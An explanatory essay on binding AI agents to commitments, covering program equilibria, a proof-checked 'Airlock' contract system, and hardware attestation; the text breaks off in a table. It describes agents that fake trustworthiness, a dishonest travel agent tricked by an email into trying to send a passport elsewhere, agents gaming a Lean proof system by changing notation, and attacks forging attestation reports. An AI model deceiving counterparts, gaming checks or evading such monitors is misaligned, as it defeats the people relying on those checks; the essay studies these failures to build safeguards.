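The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that Gauthier overlooked the best option, which is to appear trustworthy while remaining free to break promises. Someone who did this could enter every agreement and still cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this, because they cannot always hide their intentions while they negotiate.

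That reply depends on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents. A program doesn't give itself away by blushing, and nothing guarantees that an opaque agent's behaviour will reveal its intentions. This strengthens the case for a gate, since a counterpart who cannot rely on translucency needs something it can check. But it also means that an agent that only seems to have a gate would do better than one that really has it, as long as nobody could tell them apart.

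Parfit's other objection counts against being bound from the start. Gauthier compared only permanent dispositions, but people can have a disposition for a while and then lose it. Parfit thinks Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating. If someone could break a promise quickly and in secret, they would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

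The remedy for an unconstrained agent is a lock that holds from the negotiation until the agent has done its part. The agent does not need a lifelong lock, and Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to want one.

One of Parfit's examples, adapted from Schelling, shows how a temporary binding can work. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now useless. The drug works even though the man was sane until that evening, because the robber sees its effect in time. Permanent irrationality would have protected the safe equally well, but it would also have ruined the rest of the man's life.

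Another example shows how a permanent disposition can turn out badly. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other escapes this by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Handing over the coconut would be far better than dying, especially in Parfit's later version, where a rescue party has just landed on the beach. But a person who really ignores all threats will refuse.

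A permanent gate carries the same risk, because its designer chose the criterion before knowing what situations would arise. The designer could include exceptions, but each one would give counterparts another case to worry about.

### Pressure to be easy to read

No method can predict what every possible program will do, but an agent can choose to be a program that others can predict. In the same online discussion, another participant argued that agents that want cooperation will structure their code to make proofs about it as easy as possible. The same holds for agents that want others to believe their threats.

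DupocBot creates pressure of this kind because it cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify. Critch and colleagues note that these include a broad class of programs that cooperate with anyone whose cooperation is easy to verify. DupocBot's presence therefore benefits readable programs and programs that reward readability in others. Critch and colleagues left open when a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every member rewarded readability in others.

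They also describe how preparation could make later deals easier. Suppose two institutions have adopted policies, and hired staff, that will lead each to cooperate once it knows the other will. Representatives of each inspect the other thoroughly. Both institutions then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate, and because both can read it and have suitable policies, the prediction comes true. The document is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. Most of the work is in setting the policies and carrying out the inspections. An agent whose policies were suitable from the start would need only an inspection for such a deal, not a new binding.

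But readability has drawbacks. One person in the online discussion objected that an agent can't simply rewrite any algorithm in a more readable form. If it turned itself into a list of simple text-matching rules, for example, anyone could analyse it, but it might be too limited to handle a complicated situation. It would also have to guess how its counterparts would read its code, and code that suits one reader may not suit another.

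A reply in the same discussion was that only the actions the agents need to coordinate have to be readable. An agent can write a clear routine for those actions, let it take over for as long as the joint project lasts, and then go back to its usual way of deciding. The routine can specify when it ends, for instance if the other side stops cooperating. This is selective self-binding, so the pressure to be readable favours a gate on everything only where counterparts care about actions outside the routine.

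### Provable behaviour and provable cooperation

A proof gate shows that an agent's actions meet a criterion, but the criterion may not be what a counterpart wants. DefectBot, a program that ignores its opponent and always defects, is very easy to read. Critch and colleagues remark that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write a full proof of what it does. A counterpart who saw this proof would know to keep its parcel and would have no reason to make a deal.

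Even among programs that use proofs to decide, cooperation depends on what they try to prove and what they do if they find no proof. Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies cooperation from the other side, and DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies defection from the other side. The table shows what happens when each program plays against a copy of itself, provided the limit on proof length is large enough.

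| Program | Move that needs a proof | What the proof must show | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Sending the parcel | The other program will send | Both send |
| CIMCIC | Sending the parcel | If this program sends, the other will send | Both send |
| CupodBot | Keeping the parcel | The other program will keep | Both keep |
| DIMCID | Keeping the parcel | If this program sends, the other will keep | Both keep |
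| DefectBot | Neither | Nothing | Both keep |

All five programs are open to inspection, but only DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate with their own copies. They also cooperate with each other. Making cooperation the fallback does not help DIMCID, just as it did not help CupodBot.

A program can also cooperate with careful partners and take advantage of trusting ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work by the philosopher Peter Danielson, who treats agents as programs that can read and run each other. One of his programs, the reciprocal cooperator, sends its parcel only if the other program would send in return but would keep its parcel if the reciprocal cooperator didn't send. Against a copy of itself or a constrained maximizer, it cooperates and gets 2 points. Against a program that always sends, it keeps its parcel and gets 3, whereas a constrained maximizer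 would send and get 2. Being able to read this program would help someone who always sends only if they changed their behaviour in response.

Being provable can even help an agent get terms that favour it over its counterpart. The commitment folk theorem allows arrangements in which one trader averages 2.5 points and the other only 1. A gated agent could prove that it will never accept less than that 2.5 average, and its counterpart would have to take those terms or go without a deal.

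So a counterpart that reads a gate should also check that the criterion protects its own side of the deal. A representative written for one deal may protect the counterpart better, because its author knows who the counterpart is and what worries it.

### The designer's choice

The designer of a proof-gated agent, not the agent itself, chose when to bind it. A trading firm that builds such an agent presumably expects to gain from the deals it will attract. By deciding which of its agents get gates and what the criterion leaves out, the firm can bind itself selectively, agent by agent instead of deal by deal.

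Suppose the firm owns two buying agents, one with a gate and one without. The gated agent promises a supplier that it will not resell her goods to her competitors, and it keeps the promise. The other agent buys the same goods through a middleman and resells them to those competitors. The supplier loses the protection she was promised, even though every action of the gated agent passed a proof check. The firm could also have made hidden arrangements before it built the gated agent, as the locksmith did before he signed.

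The supplier needs a restriction on everything the firm controls that could hurt her, including agents it has not built yet. If the firm puts gates only on agents that deal with the public, that choice shows where it wants to stay free, much as the builder's choice did when he left out the cellar.

An unconstrained agent can also act as a designer by building a new agent, installing a proof gate in it before its first action, and giving it the goods for a deal. The new agent has then been proof-gated since its construction, even if that was only five minutes earlier. A counterpart can learn very little from this agent's spotless record, because its builder had years to prepare.

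Building the gate early still has one advantage. A designer who fixes the criterion years before a deal doesn't know who the counterpart will be or which loophole will be worth having, whereas an agent that writes its representative just before the deal knows both. An early gate therefore protects best against arrangements aimed at one particular counterpart, as long as the designer can't change it later or send another agent around it.

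## The case for checking actions and ignoring the agent's design

On this third view, an outside check on each action binds any agent, so a counterpart can ignore both the agent's inner design and its history. The supplier who feared that a firm would resell her goods would not need to know who built the firm's agents, or when, if none of them could do anything with the goods without passing a check she trusted.

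*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi published in October 2026, develops this view most fully. They argue that ordinary contracts are not enough for AI agents. A court can make the company behind an agent pay for a breach, but the agent may not care about penalties, and money can't undo every harm. So they want a mechanism that prevents breaches.

### A contract for a three-night trip

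Their main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The trip commits the family to at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Only the consulate may receive the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

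No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the two sides choose an "expert" when they sign the contract. Here the expert is an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats the model's recorded ratings as final.

The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose software anyone can read. Before signing, both sides use attestation, evidence from the hardware, to confirm that the Airlock is running that software. The Airlock holds the passport and, separate from the travel budget, an escrow of 300 euros. If the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the 300 euros to the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

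The agent reasons and calls tools as usual, but it must attach a proof to every call. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

### What the agent has to prove

Each tool comes with a model, which must describe every state the system could pass through while the tool runs. The booking tool's model has to cover a booking that succeeds, fails or times out, and anything else that might change in the meantime, such as a new email arriving. A model may also include states that never occur.

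The Airlock uses the contract, the tool's model and what the agent can see to work out the statement that the agent must prove. Ciliberto and colleagues call this statement the obligation. Let C(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and let D(*s*, *s′*) mean that a call starting in *s* might pass through *s′*. The agent must consider every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what it can see. For each one, it must prove that

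D(*s*, *s′*) implies C(*s′*), for every *s′*,

and that D(*s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*.

The second condition stops the agent from getting permission for calls that nobody has analysed. If the model doesn't cover some kind of call, it lists no states for that call, so "every listed state satisfies the clauses" is true because there are no states to check.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing the notation. Such a change can make the required statement trivial, so that a valid proof of it shows nothing.

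Finding a proof takes time, and the facts can change while the agent searches. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that checks the deadline and closes the contract if necessary. The agent's request specifies how many runs of this routine may pass before the call starts, and the proof must cover every change that could happen during those runs. A proof that arrives later is useless. An accepted proof authorises only one call.

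### How the trip goes

The agency's agent in the example is dishonest. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission.

| Call | What the agent must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for 260 euros | The recorded rating is at least 7, and the total stays within 2,000 euros | Refused, because the hotel has no recorded rating |
| Ask for a rating of the Belvedere, twice | Asking breaks no clause | Accepted, with a rating of 5 both times |
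| Book the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | 8 is at least 7, and 0 + 900 is at most 2,000 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The contract allows this recipient | Refused |
| Claim the 300 euros while the visa is pending | The agent has all three bookings and the visa | Refused |
| Claim the 300 euros after the consulate grants the visa | The agent has all three bookings and the visa | Accepted, and the agency receives the money |

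The Airlock answers the second request for a rating by looking up the recorded answer, so the rating stays the same. The email with the address came from someone trying to trick the agent into sending the passport to the wrong place. The Airlock refuses these calls because the agent would have to prove statements that are false. It does not detect the trick or the commission.

A simpler safeguard would be a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros a night. Three nights would then cost at most 1,800 euros, which protects the budget. But the rule would also rule out the Aurora at 900 euros, even if the other two nights cost 500 euros each and the trip came to 1,900. With proofs, the agent can divide the budget as it likes. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same tool models and the same information, no safe rule can allow a call whose obligation is false. The obligation itself is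 therefore the most permissive safe rule, although an agent that can't find a proof will still have to forgo some safe calls.

### Custody and the payment ledger

Checking the agent's calls would achieve little if the agent could also act without making them, so the Airlock holds whatever the contract protects. The agent can ask the Airlock to send the passport to the consulate or make a payment, but it never sees the passport's contents or has the password to the account.

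Custody also has to deal with payments that are under way. Before the Airlock asks the payment provider to pay anyone, it writes the maximum amount in a ledger. For each payment, this gives

amount charged ≤ limit sent to the provider ≤ limit in the ledger.

The first inequality depends on the provider, which must never charge more than the limit. The second depends on the Airlock, which must write the ledger entry first and never remove or reduce it. Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the ledger's total, which the contract caps at 2,000 euros.

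Suppose the Airlock instead recorded payments only when receipts arrived. The agent could book a room for 900 euros and then, before the receipt came, another for 1,500. The family would owe 2,400 euros. The ledger prevents this by counting each payment when the Airlock sends the instruction, so the second call fails because 900 + 1,500 is more than 2,000. For the same reason, the ledger also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

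### The guarantees and their assumptions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* has three main theorems about what happens once a contract is in place. Theorem 1 guarantees that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits and however it chooses them. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later operation is either a call with a valid proof or a run of the control routine, which the two sides have checked in advance. In both cases the clauses hold throughout the operation and at its end, so the next operation also starts in a state that satisfies them.

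Under Theorem 2, a standard contract can end in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it never held, for instance because the escrow never arrived. It ends in settlement only if the goal held when settlement began, and in termination only if the control routine found one of the agreed reasons, such as a refused visa.

Both theorems are about the Airlock's records. Theorem 5 extends them to the world and to every agent, including a malicious one. It also guarantees that if the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. The deadline is itself a clause, so letting the contract run past it would be a violation, which Theorem 1 rules out.

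The first two theorems need the first four assumptions in the table. Theorem 5 needs all seven.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that a hotel's rating is high enough |
| The tool models include everything that can happen | The booking site adds a fee that the model left out |
| The control routine starts the contract correctly and keeps to the clauses | The refund takes longer than the routine allowed for |
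| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the name of the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as held |
| The clauses and goal express what the two sides want | The contract doesn't say which city the hotels should be in |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a second copy of the payment card |

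None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or intelligible. Most concern software and services that the two sides can examine before choosing an agent and don't have to examine again for the next agent. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest writing down the evidence for each assumption and who is responsible if it turns out to be false.

An independent project divides the work in a similar way. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) describe contracts that limit an agent's effects, spending and disclosures, and a monitor that enforces them whatever the agent's policy is. They check the formal core in Lean, but say this doesn't show that the monitor catches every action on a real machine. Their contract language is simple enough for a program to decide whether an action is allowed, so the agent doesn't have to supply proofs, but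 the language can express fewer kinds of clause.

### A gate for the length of one contract

The Airlock is a proof gate that applies to an agent for one job. The agency's agent needs no proofs for what it does before or after the contract, or for other customers. The Airlock would provide exactly the same guarantees for a proof-gated agent as for an unconstrained one, so the family would gain nothing in this deal from the proof-gated agent's years behind a gate.

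This strengthens the case for selective self-binding. In the earlier calculation, binding subtracted 1 point per deal, and the selective agent fell behind when deals were common. Making the contract from reviewed templates and ready-made tool models could reduce that loss. If binding subtracted only 0.4 points, the selective agent would do better even if every encounter offered a deal, by 8.6 points to 8.5. The agent still has to find proofs while under contract, but proving that a booking fits a budget is easier than proving that it meets a criterion meant for every situation the agent might face.

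With a proof gate alone, an agent that finds no proof in time keeps its parcel by default. The Airlock also helps with this problem. Suppose the parcels are digital files, and both traders place them in the Airlock before the contract starts. The Airlock swaps the files if the contract settles and returns them if it terminates. If the agent can't find a proof, or decides not to look for one, each trader gets its own file back and ends with 1 point, and neither can end up with both files. The agent has no reason to refuse, because it gets 2 points by settling and only 1 by refusing.

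The same arrangement protects the agent from its counterpart. Once the travel agency's agent has proved that the trip is ready, the family can't withhold the 300 euros by complaining about the hotel. A proof-gated agent that dealt with the family directly would lack this protection, because its gate restricts only the agent.

An agent's past still matters in one respect, because the agent may already have copied what the contract is meant to protect. The family gave the passport directly to the Airlock, so the agency never had a chance to copy it. If the agency had held the passport the week before, it might have kept a copy, which the Airlock couldn't control. Ignoring an agent's past is therefore safest when everything the contract protects comes from the counterpart, or when having had it earlier gives the agent no advantage.

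### What has to go right outside the proof

The isolation assumption lets the guarantees apply to every agent. It covers the AI model, the code that runs it and any other process working for it. If the agency's agent could also pay hotels directly, a tool model that left out these payments would be wrong. A tool model that included them would have to allow for the agent overspending at any moment, so the agent could never prove that a booking kept to the budget. The Airlock would then refuse every booking, which might keep the budget safe from calls made through the Airlock but would leave the family without a trip.

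Isolation can conflict with the way companies usually run AI models. If the agent sends its observations to a model on another company's servers, that company sees them, even if every tool call has a valid proof. The two sides must either accept that company as a recipient or run the model somewhere that keeps the information private. The contract covers what the agent's owner does with other agents and assets only to the extent that its clauses and tools apply to them.

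The tool models and records also have to describe the world accurately. A confirmation from a booking service shows only that the service sent it, not that the hotel is holding a room. The agency could earn its 300 euros by collecting genuine confirmations from a hotel that has double-booked, unless the hotel reliably keeps its reservations until they expire. No proof about software can establish that the hotel will do so, so the two sides need other evidence or someone who will compensate them if the hotel doesn't.

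Even a perfectly enforced contract may be the wrong one. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest using AI "formalizers" that draft clauses from an ordinary description and then look for absurd outcomes the clauses would allow. Easier proofs won't solve this problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article from a company that verifies software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the right models, assumptions and specifications.

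A counterpart can ignore the agent's design completely only if the contract covers everything the counterpart cares about. An agent that wanted the family to have a good trip would book matching dates whether or not the contract mentioned them. An agent that wanted only the 300 euros would book whatever was easiest, and one that earned commissions might look for the gaps in the contract that paid best. The Airlock gives the family the same guarantee with all three agents, but the holiday the family gets depends on which one it hires.

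The Airlock also can't make an agent do the work. The agency's agent could do nothing for 30 days. The family would get its 300 euros back but have no trip, and by then the good hotels might be full. A refund makes up for this only if the family had little to lose by waiting. An honest agent might also fail because it can't find a proof in time. No general procedure can settle every obligation, although routine ones about budgets and recipients need only simple arithmetic or a short search.

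The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are only schematic. Ciliberto and colleagues provide a Lean version of the definitions and theorems, but future tests will have to show whether agents can do useful work this way with acceptable overhead. They say these tests must count finished tasks and refused calls as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every call would have no violations.

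They also treat only one agent under one contract, and leave chains of subcontracts and cases where several agents share resources to a second paper. Many deals would need such arrangements. The travel agency might want to hire a visa specialist, whose own agent would need the passport. The family would then need some assurance that the rule about the consulate still applied once that agent had the passport.

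### A handshake for opaque agents

In *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), Ondras proposes a smaller device for agents that can't read one another's code. Each agent goes through a wrapper, where it makes a binding declaration, or "attestation", that it will cooperate or defect. The results apply to games like the stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but cooperating alone is risky.

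Suppose a fallen tree blocks the drive that two neighbours share, and it takes two people to move it. If both turn up on Saturday, each gets 4 points. A neighbour who turns up alone gets 0, and one who stays at home gets 3 whatever the other does. Unlike the traders in the parcel exchange, neither can gain by letting the other down. But a neighbour should turn up only if the other is more than 75% likely to come, so two well-meaning neighbours may both stay at home.

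One wrapper that would solve this problem, the handshake, has both neighbours turn up if both declare cooperation and stay at home otherwise. Declaring cooperation then gives 4 points if the other neighbour does the same and 3 if not, while declaring defection always gives 3. So declaring cooperation is sometimes better and never worse. Ondras proves in Lean that this holds for every game of the stag hunt type, with two or more players and equal or unequal payoffs. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium, since a neighbour who expects the other to declare defection gains nothing by declaring cooperation. But mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

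The theorem doesn't cover the parcel exchange, in which each trader is tempted to cheat. The simple wrapper above would work there too if it controlled both parcels, because the traders could then only get 2 points each or 1 point each. The difficulty is making the declarations binding. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which covers the same result, identifies the result's one outside assumption, that an external attestation faithfully reflects the agent's intent. The Lean code includes one example that meets this assumption and one that fails it, which shows that the assumption is a real requirement.

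For an opaque agent, this assumption leaves most of the original problem unsolved, since the counterpart wanted a commitment because it couldn't tell what the agent intended. The Airlock avoids the problem by holding the passport and the money, so the agent's intentions don't have to match its declarations. Ondras suggests supporting the handshake with hardware attestation and digital credentials, but only sketches how they would work. Hardware can provide evidence about which program produced a declaration, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does for a safety filter that runs around an agent. The declaration becomes a commitment only if that program also controls what the agent does next.

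## Whether anyone can show which code is running

In a program game, the same computer shows the programs and runs them, so nobody can show one program and run another. Strangers outside such a game have no such computer. An agent could send its counterpart the code of DupocBot and then run a program that keeps the parcel. The counterpart's proof that DupocBot cooperates would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the program the agent actually runs.

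The counterpart needs evidence about the machine the agent runs on. If it only runs the code on its own computer and compares the results with what the agent does, a dishonest agent can follow the code during the test and stop once the parcel arrives.

### Building a machine together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested a way for two AIs to avoid having to inspect each other's code. They bargain until they agree on a program that will make decisions for both. They then build a new machine to run it, and each watches the whole construction. Once it is built, they transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Dai called the technology this would need "secure joint construction". He thought an AI could prove which code it was running in a similar way, by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched.

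Observers from rival parties do something similar when they check that a ballot box is empty before the polls open and watch an official seal it. They don't have to trust each other or work out what is inside a box that arrived sealed.

Another participant wanted a model simple enough to program, such as a tournament between two short Python programs, because mistakes are hard to notice in informal arguments. Dai replied with a game that includes a construction service.

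1. Each player sends the service a text.
2. The service builds one machine for each different text and uses the text as the machine's program.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Dai's equilibrium, all players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done both and defects otherwise. A trader gains nothing by submitting a different text, as with Tennenholtz's program, or by holding back its parcel.

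This satisfied the other participant, who remarked that programs able to read each other's code seem able to do everything that merging AIs can. They could even settle a dispute by simulating a game of chess. But Dai's model assumes that the service always builds the machine it was asked for and that a transfer leaves nothing behind. These assumptions replace the program game's assumption that each program sees the other's true text, and engineers could at least try to make them hold.

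In a later discussion, a critic objected that an AI able to deceive its counterpart about its own code might also deceive it about the new machine they build. This is too pessimistic when both sides understand the parts, because checking a simple machine during its construction is much easier than reading the intentions of an existing AI. The objection is stronger when one side made the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that anyone who distrusts a chip's designer must check both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no backdoor.

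### Escrowing code on attested hardware

Attestation provides part of what Dai's construction service does with far fewer resources, because a chip records the program as it loads. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works in a system from the chipmaker AMD, which protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from whoever operates the real one. Intel and Arm have similar systems.

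Suppose the parcels are digital files, and the agent wants to escrow a representative that will swap them. The process has four steps.

**Measurement.** As the representative loads, a security processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of it, one block of memory at a time:

new fingerprint = SHA-384(old fingerprint, hash of the block's contents, the block's address, type and permissions).

SHA-384 turns any data into 384 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Changing one byte of the representative, or loading the blocks in a different order, changes the final fingerprint.

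The running representative asks for a report containing the fingerprint, the versions of the chip's internal software, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the representative chooses. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into the chip.

To verify the code, the counterpart reads the representative's source code, compiles it and computes the expected fingerprint. This requires a compiler that produces identical bytes every time. The counterpart then uses AMD's certificates to confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, and checks that the fingerprint matches, debugging is off and the chip's software is recent. The 64 bytes should include a random number the counterpart has just sent, which shows that the report is new. They can also identify the connection's encryption key, which shows that the counterpart is talking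 to the program in the report.

The traders encrypt their files and send the decryption keys to the representative. The system can seal these keys so that only a machine in the same measured state can recover them. The agent can still replace the representative with another program, but that program will have a different fingerprint and won't be able to open the files.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues note that a program with a backdoor gets a valid fingerprint like any other. The counterpart can deal with this by proving what a short representative will do, but it can't do the same for a huge, opaque agent. The fingerprint also covers only the program as it was at the start, so it won't show whether someone has since exploited a bug.

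The system doesn't guarantee that the program will keep running, because whoever operates the machine can switch it off. If the agent is the operator, it could wait until both files are inside and then threaten to switch the machine off unless the counterpart hands over something extra. A neutral operator would have less reason to make that threat.

Even a valid report may not show which machine the counterpart is talking to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that attackers could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user's knowledge. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real services, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. A counterpart could therefore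 check an honest representative and then send its parcel to a different machine.

### Committing to forget

Attested hardware could also support commitments that people can't easily make. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that can commit to forgetting something. They mention the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that buyers of information want to inspect it before they pay, but have no reason to pay once they have seen it. An AI buyer could inspect the information inside an attested program that deletes everything the buyer learned unless it buys.

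Forgetting can also help a seller. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer values it equally on both days, at an amount between 0 and 1 that the shop doesn't know. Every amount is equally likely.

A shop that remembers the first day will use what it learned to set its price on the second. In equilibrium, it charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, it charges 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise it charges 0.3 again. The customer foresees this, so only a customer who values the product at 0.6 or more buys on the first day. The shop's average income is

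0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

The first term covers customers who buy twice, and the second covers those who value the product at 0.3 to 0.6 and buy only on the second day.

A shop that forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days. Half of customers buy both times, so its average income per customer is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The shop earns more than one that remembers, because customers have no reason to hide how much they value the product.

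The customer has to believe that the shop will forget. If the shop only pretended to forget, it could lower the price to 0.25 on the second day for customers who had refused to pay 0.5 on the first. Half of them would accept, and its average income would rise to 0.5625. But customers who expected the discount would be more willing to refuse on the first day. Attestation could show that the shop's pricing program deletes its records, but it couldn't show that no other program has kept them.

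Commitments of this kind suit an agent that binds itself selectively, because it can forget one customer or one secret and remember everything else. The hardware need not slow the agent down much. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which Nvidia's version of the hardware reduced the performance of AI models by less than 7%.

### Broken attestation systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the hardware that this kind of escrow depends on. The table lists four attacks that undermined the reports themselves.

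| Attack | Made public | Result | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Stolen signing keys from Intel and AMD systems | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips | May 2026 | A stolen secret from which the chip derives its signing keys | Software access |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Forged reports from Intel's system | One brief physical visit and control of the machine's software |
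| Mior | November 2026 | Forged reports from AMD's system | Control of the server's basic software |

The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail worked even on some fully updated machines. The stolen keys also let the researchers undermine Nvidia's attestation, so that someone could run an AI model without protection while appearing to protect it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple. A few weeks earlier, researchers had published two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, on machines with an older type of memory.

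In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a hardware attack of the same name to forge reports on Intel's system, so that a virtual machine with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. AMD's system is also vulnerable to the attack, but they didn't demonstrate forged reports on it. The parts for each attack device cost $159, not counting research and assembly.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack, also called Mior, that can forge valid reports without physical access to the machine. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers tested it on one recent AMD chip and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable. In a separate test, all 1,000 attempts to read and change protected memory succeeded. AMD released one fix in August and planned to send server makers another in December.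 Skyfall, an attack that researchers made public the same week, can steal secrets from a protected machine, including a disk-encryption key, but does not forge reports.

A forged report carries a valid signature, so a counterpart can't recognise it from the report alone and has to ask who controls the machine. An agent that runs its representative on its own server has the access these attacks require. The same hardware gives better evidence when a company with no interest in the deal controls it, although De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that rogue technicians, people who handle the equipment in transit and governments might also get access.

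Chipmakers don't promise protection against all of this. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the software that runs the server as untrusted but relies on whoever physically holds the chip not to tamper with it. In a deal between strangers, that person may have the most to gain from tampering.

Updates help only if the counterpart can tell whether the machine has them. Normally the report includes this information. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's Milan chips. Asad and colleagues explain that it lets attackers forge reports claiming any software version on the affected chips. AMD has patched the flaw that started the attack, but attackers still have any secrets they stole before the patch.

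The risk of an attack also depends on the value of the deal. Few people would visit a data centre and fit a device to steal a parcel worth $20, but needing $159 of parts wouldn't deter someone from stealing one worth $1 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that existing AI chips are probably insecure against the most capable governments. For a large deal, the traders could split each decryption key between two machines that have different operators and chips from different makers, so that an attacker would have to break into both.

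### Timing a machine

Attestation by timing doesn't use signing keys. A verifier who knows exactly how fast a machine is can give it a task that fully occupies its memory and processor. If the machine is also running hidden code, the task will take longer.

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built a working version for a small, cheap computer. First, the computer loads the program and data that the verifier expects, which fill its fastest memory. Call the numbers stored there *v*₀, *v*₁ and so on up to *v*_d. The verifier sends random values, and the computer uses them to calculate

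(*v*₀ ⊕ *s*₀) + (*v*₁ ⊕ *s*₁)*x* + … + (*v*_d ⊕ *s*_d)*x*^d, modulo a prime *p*.

The number *x* is random, the computer derives each *s* from the random values, and ⊕ means combining two numbers bit by bit. The result modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing it by *p*. If *p* is large, changing even one number in memory will almost certainly change the answer.

A cheat needs the original contents to get the right answer but also needs somewhere to keep its own code. Since the fast memory is full, it has to keep moving data to and from slower storage. If the hidden code takes up *S* bytes and the slower storage can move *B* bytes a second, each pass through the memory takes at least *S*/*B* seconds longer. After *P* passes, the delay is at least

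*P* × *S*/*B* seconds.

With enough passes, the extra time exceeds the normal variation in the computer's speed. The prototype made 500 passes over 192 kilobytes in about ten seconds and could detect a single added instruction.

A timing test can show whether a device is still compromised even after someone has stolen its keys, because the test relies on no secret and knowing how it works doesn't make the slower storage any faster. Doku and Dinda point out that no cryptographic test can do this once the keys are stolen.

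The verifier doesn't have to trust a manufacturer to keep keys safe, but must know that the hardware is what it appears to be. In Doku and Dinda's system, the verifier has physical possession of the device, nobody has modified its hardware, its clock runs at a fixed speed, and other components can't interfere. The verifier also needs timings from a trusted copy of the device. If an agent kept possession of the device, it could install faster memory or send the verifier's question to a faster computer.

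The method therefore suits two traders who meet in person with a simple computer that both have examined. A short representative would fit in 192 kilobytes, and so might a small proof checker, but a modern AI model would not. *SAGE* (2022) applies software-based attestation to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, but it still needs a protected part of the main processor to run a trusted program. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing to identify a particular graphics processor without a manufacturer's key, and combines this with network evidence to reject false claims about the processor's location. That could help a counterpart check that it is talking to the right machine, but it doesn't show which program the machine is running.

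### Whether an older gate is easier to trust

A proof-gated agent has to show that its gate is running, just as an unconstrained agent has to show that its representative is running. Someone who can forge a report about a representative can also forge one about a gate. The agents differ in how much else they have to show.

| What the counterpart must confirm | Proof-gated agent | Selective agent |
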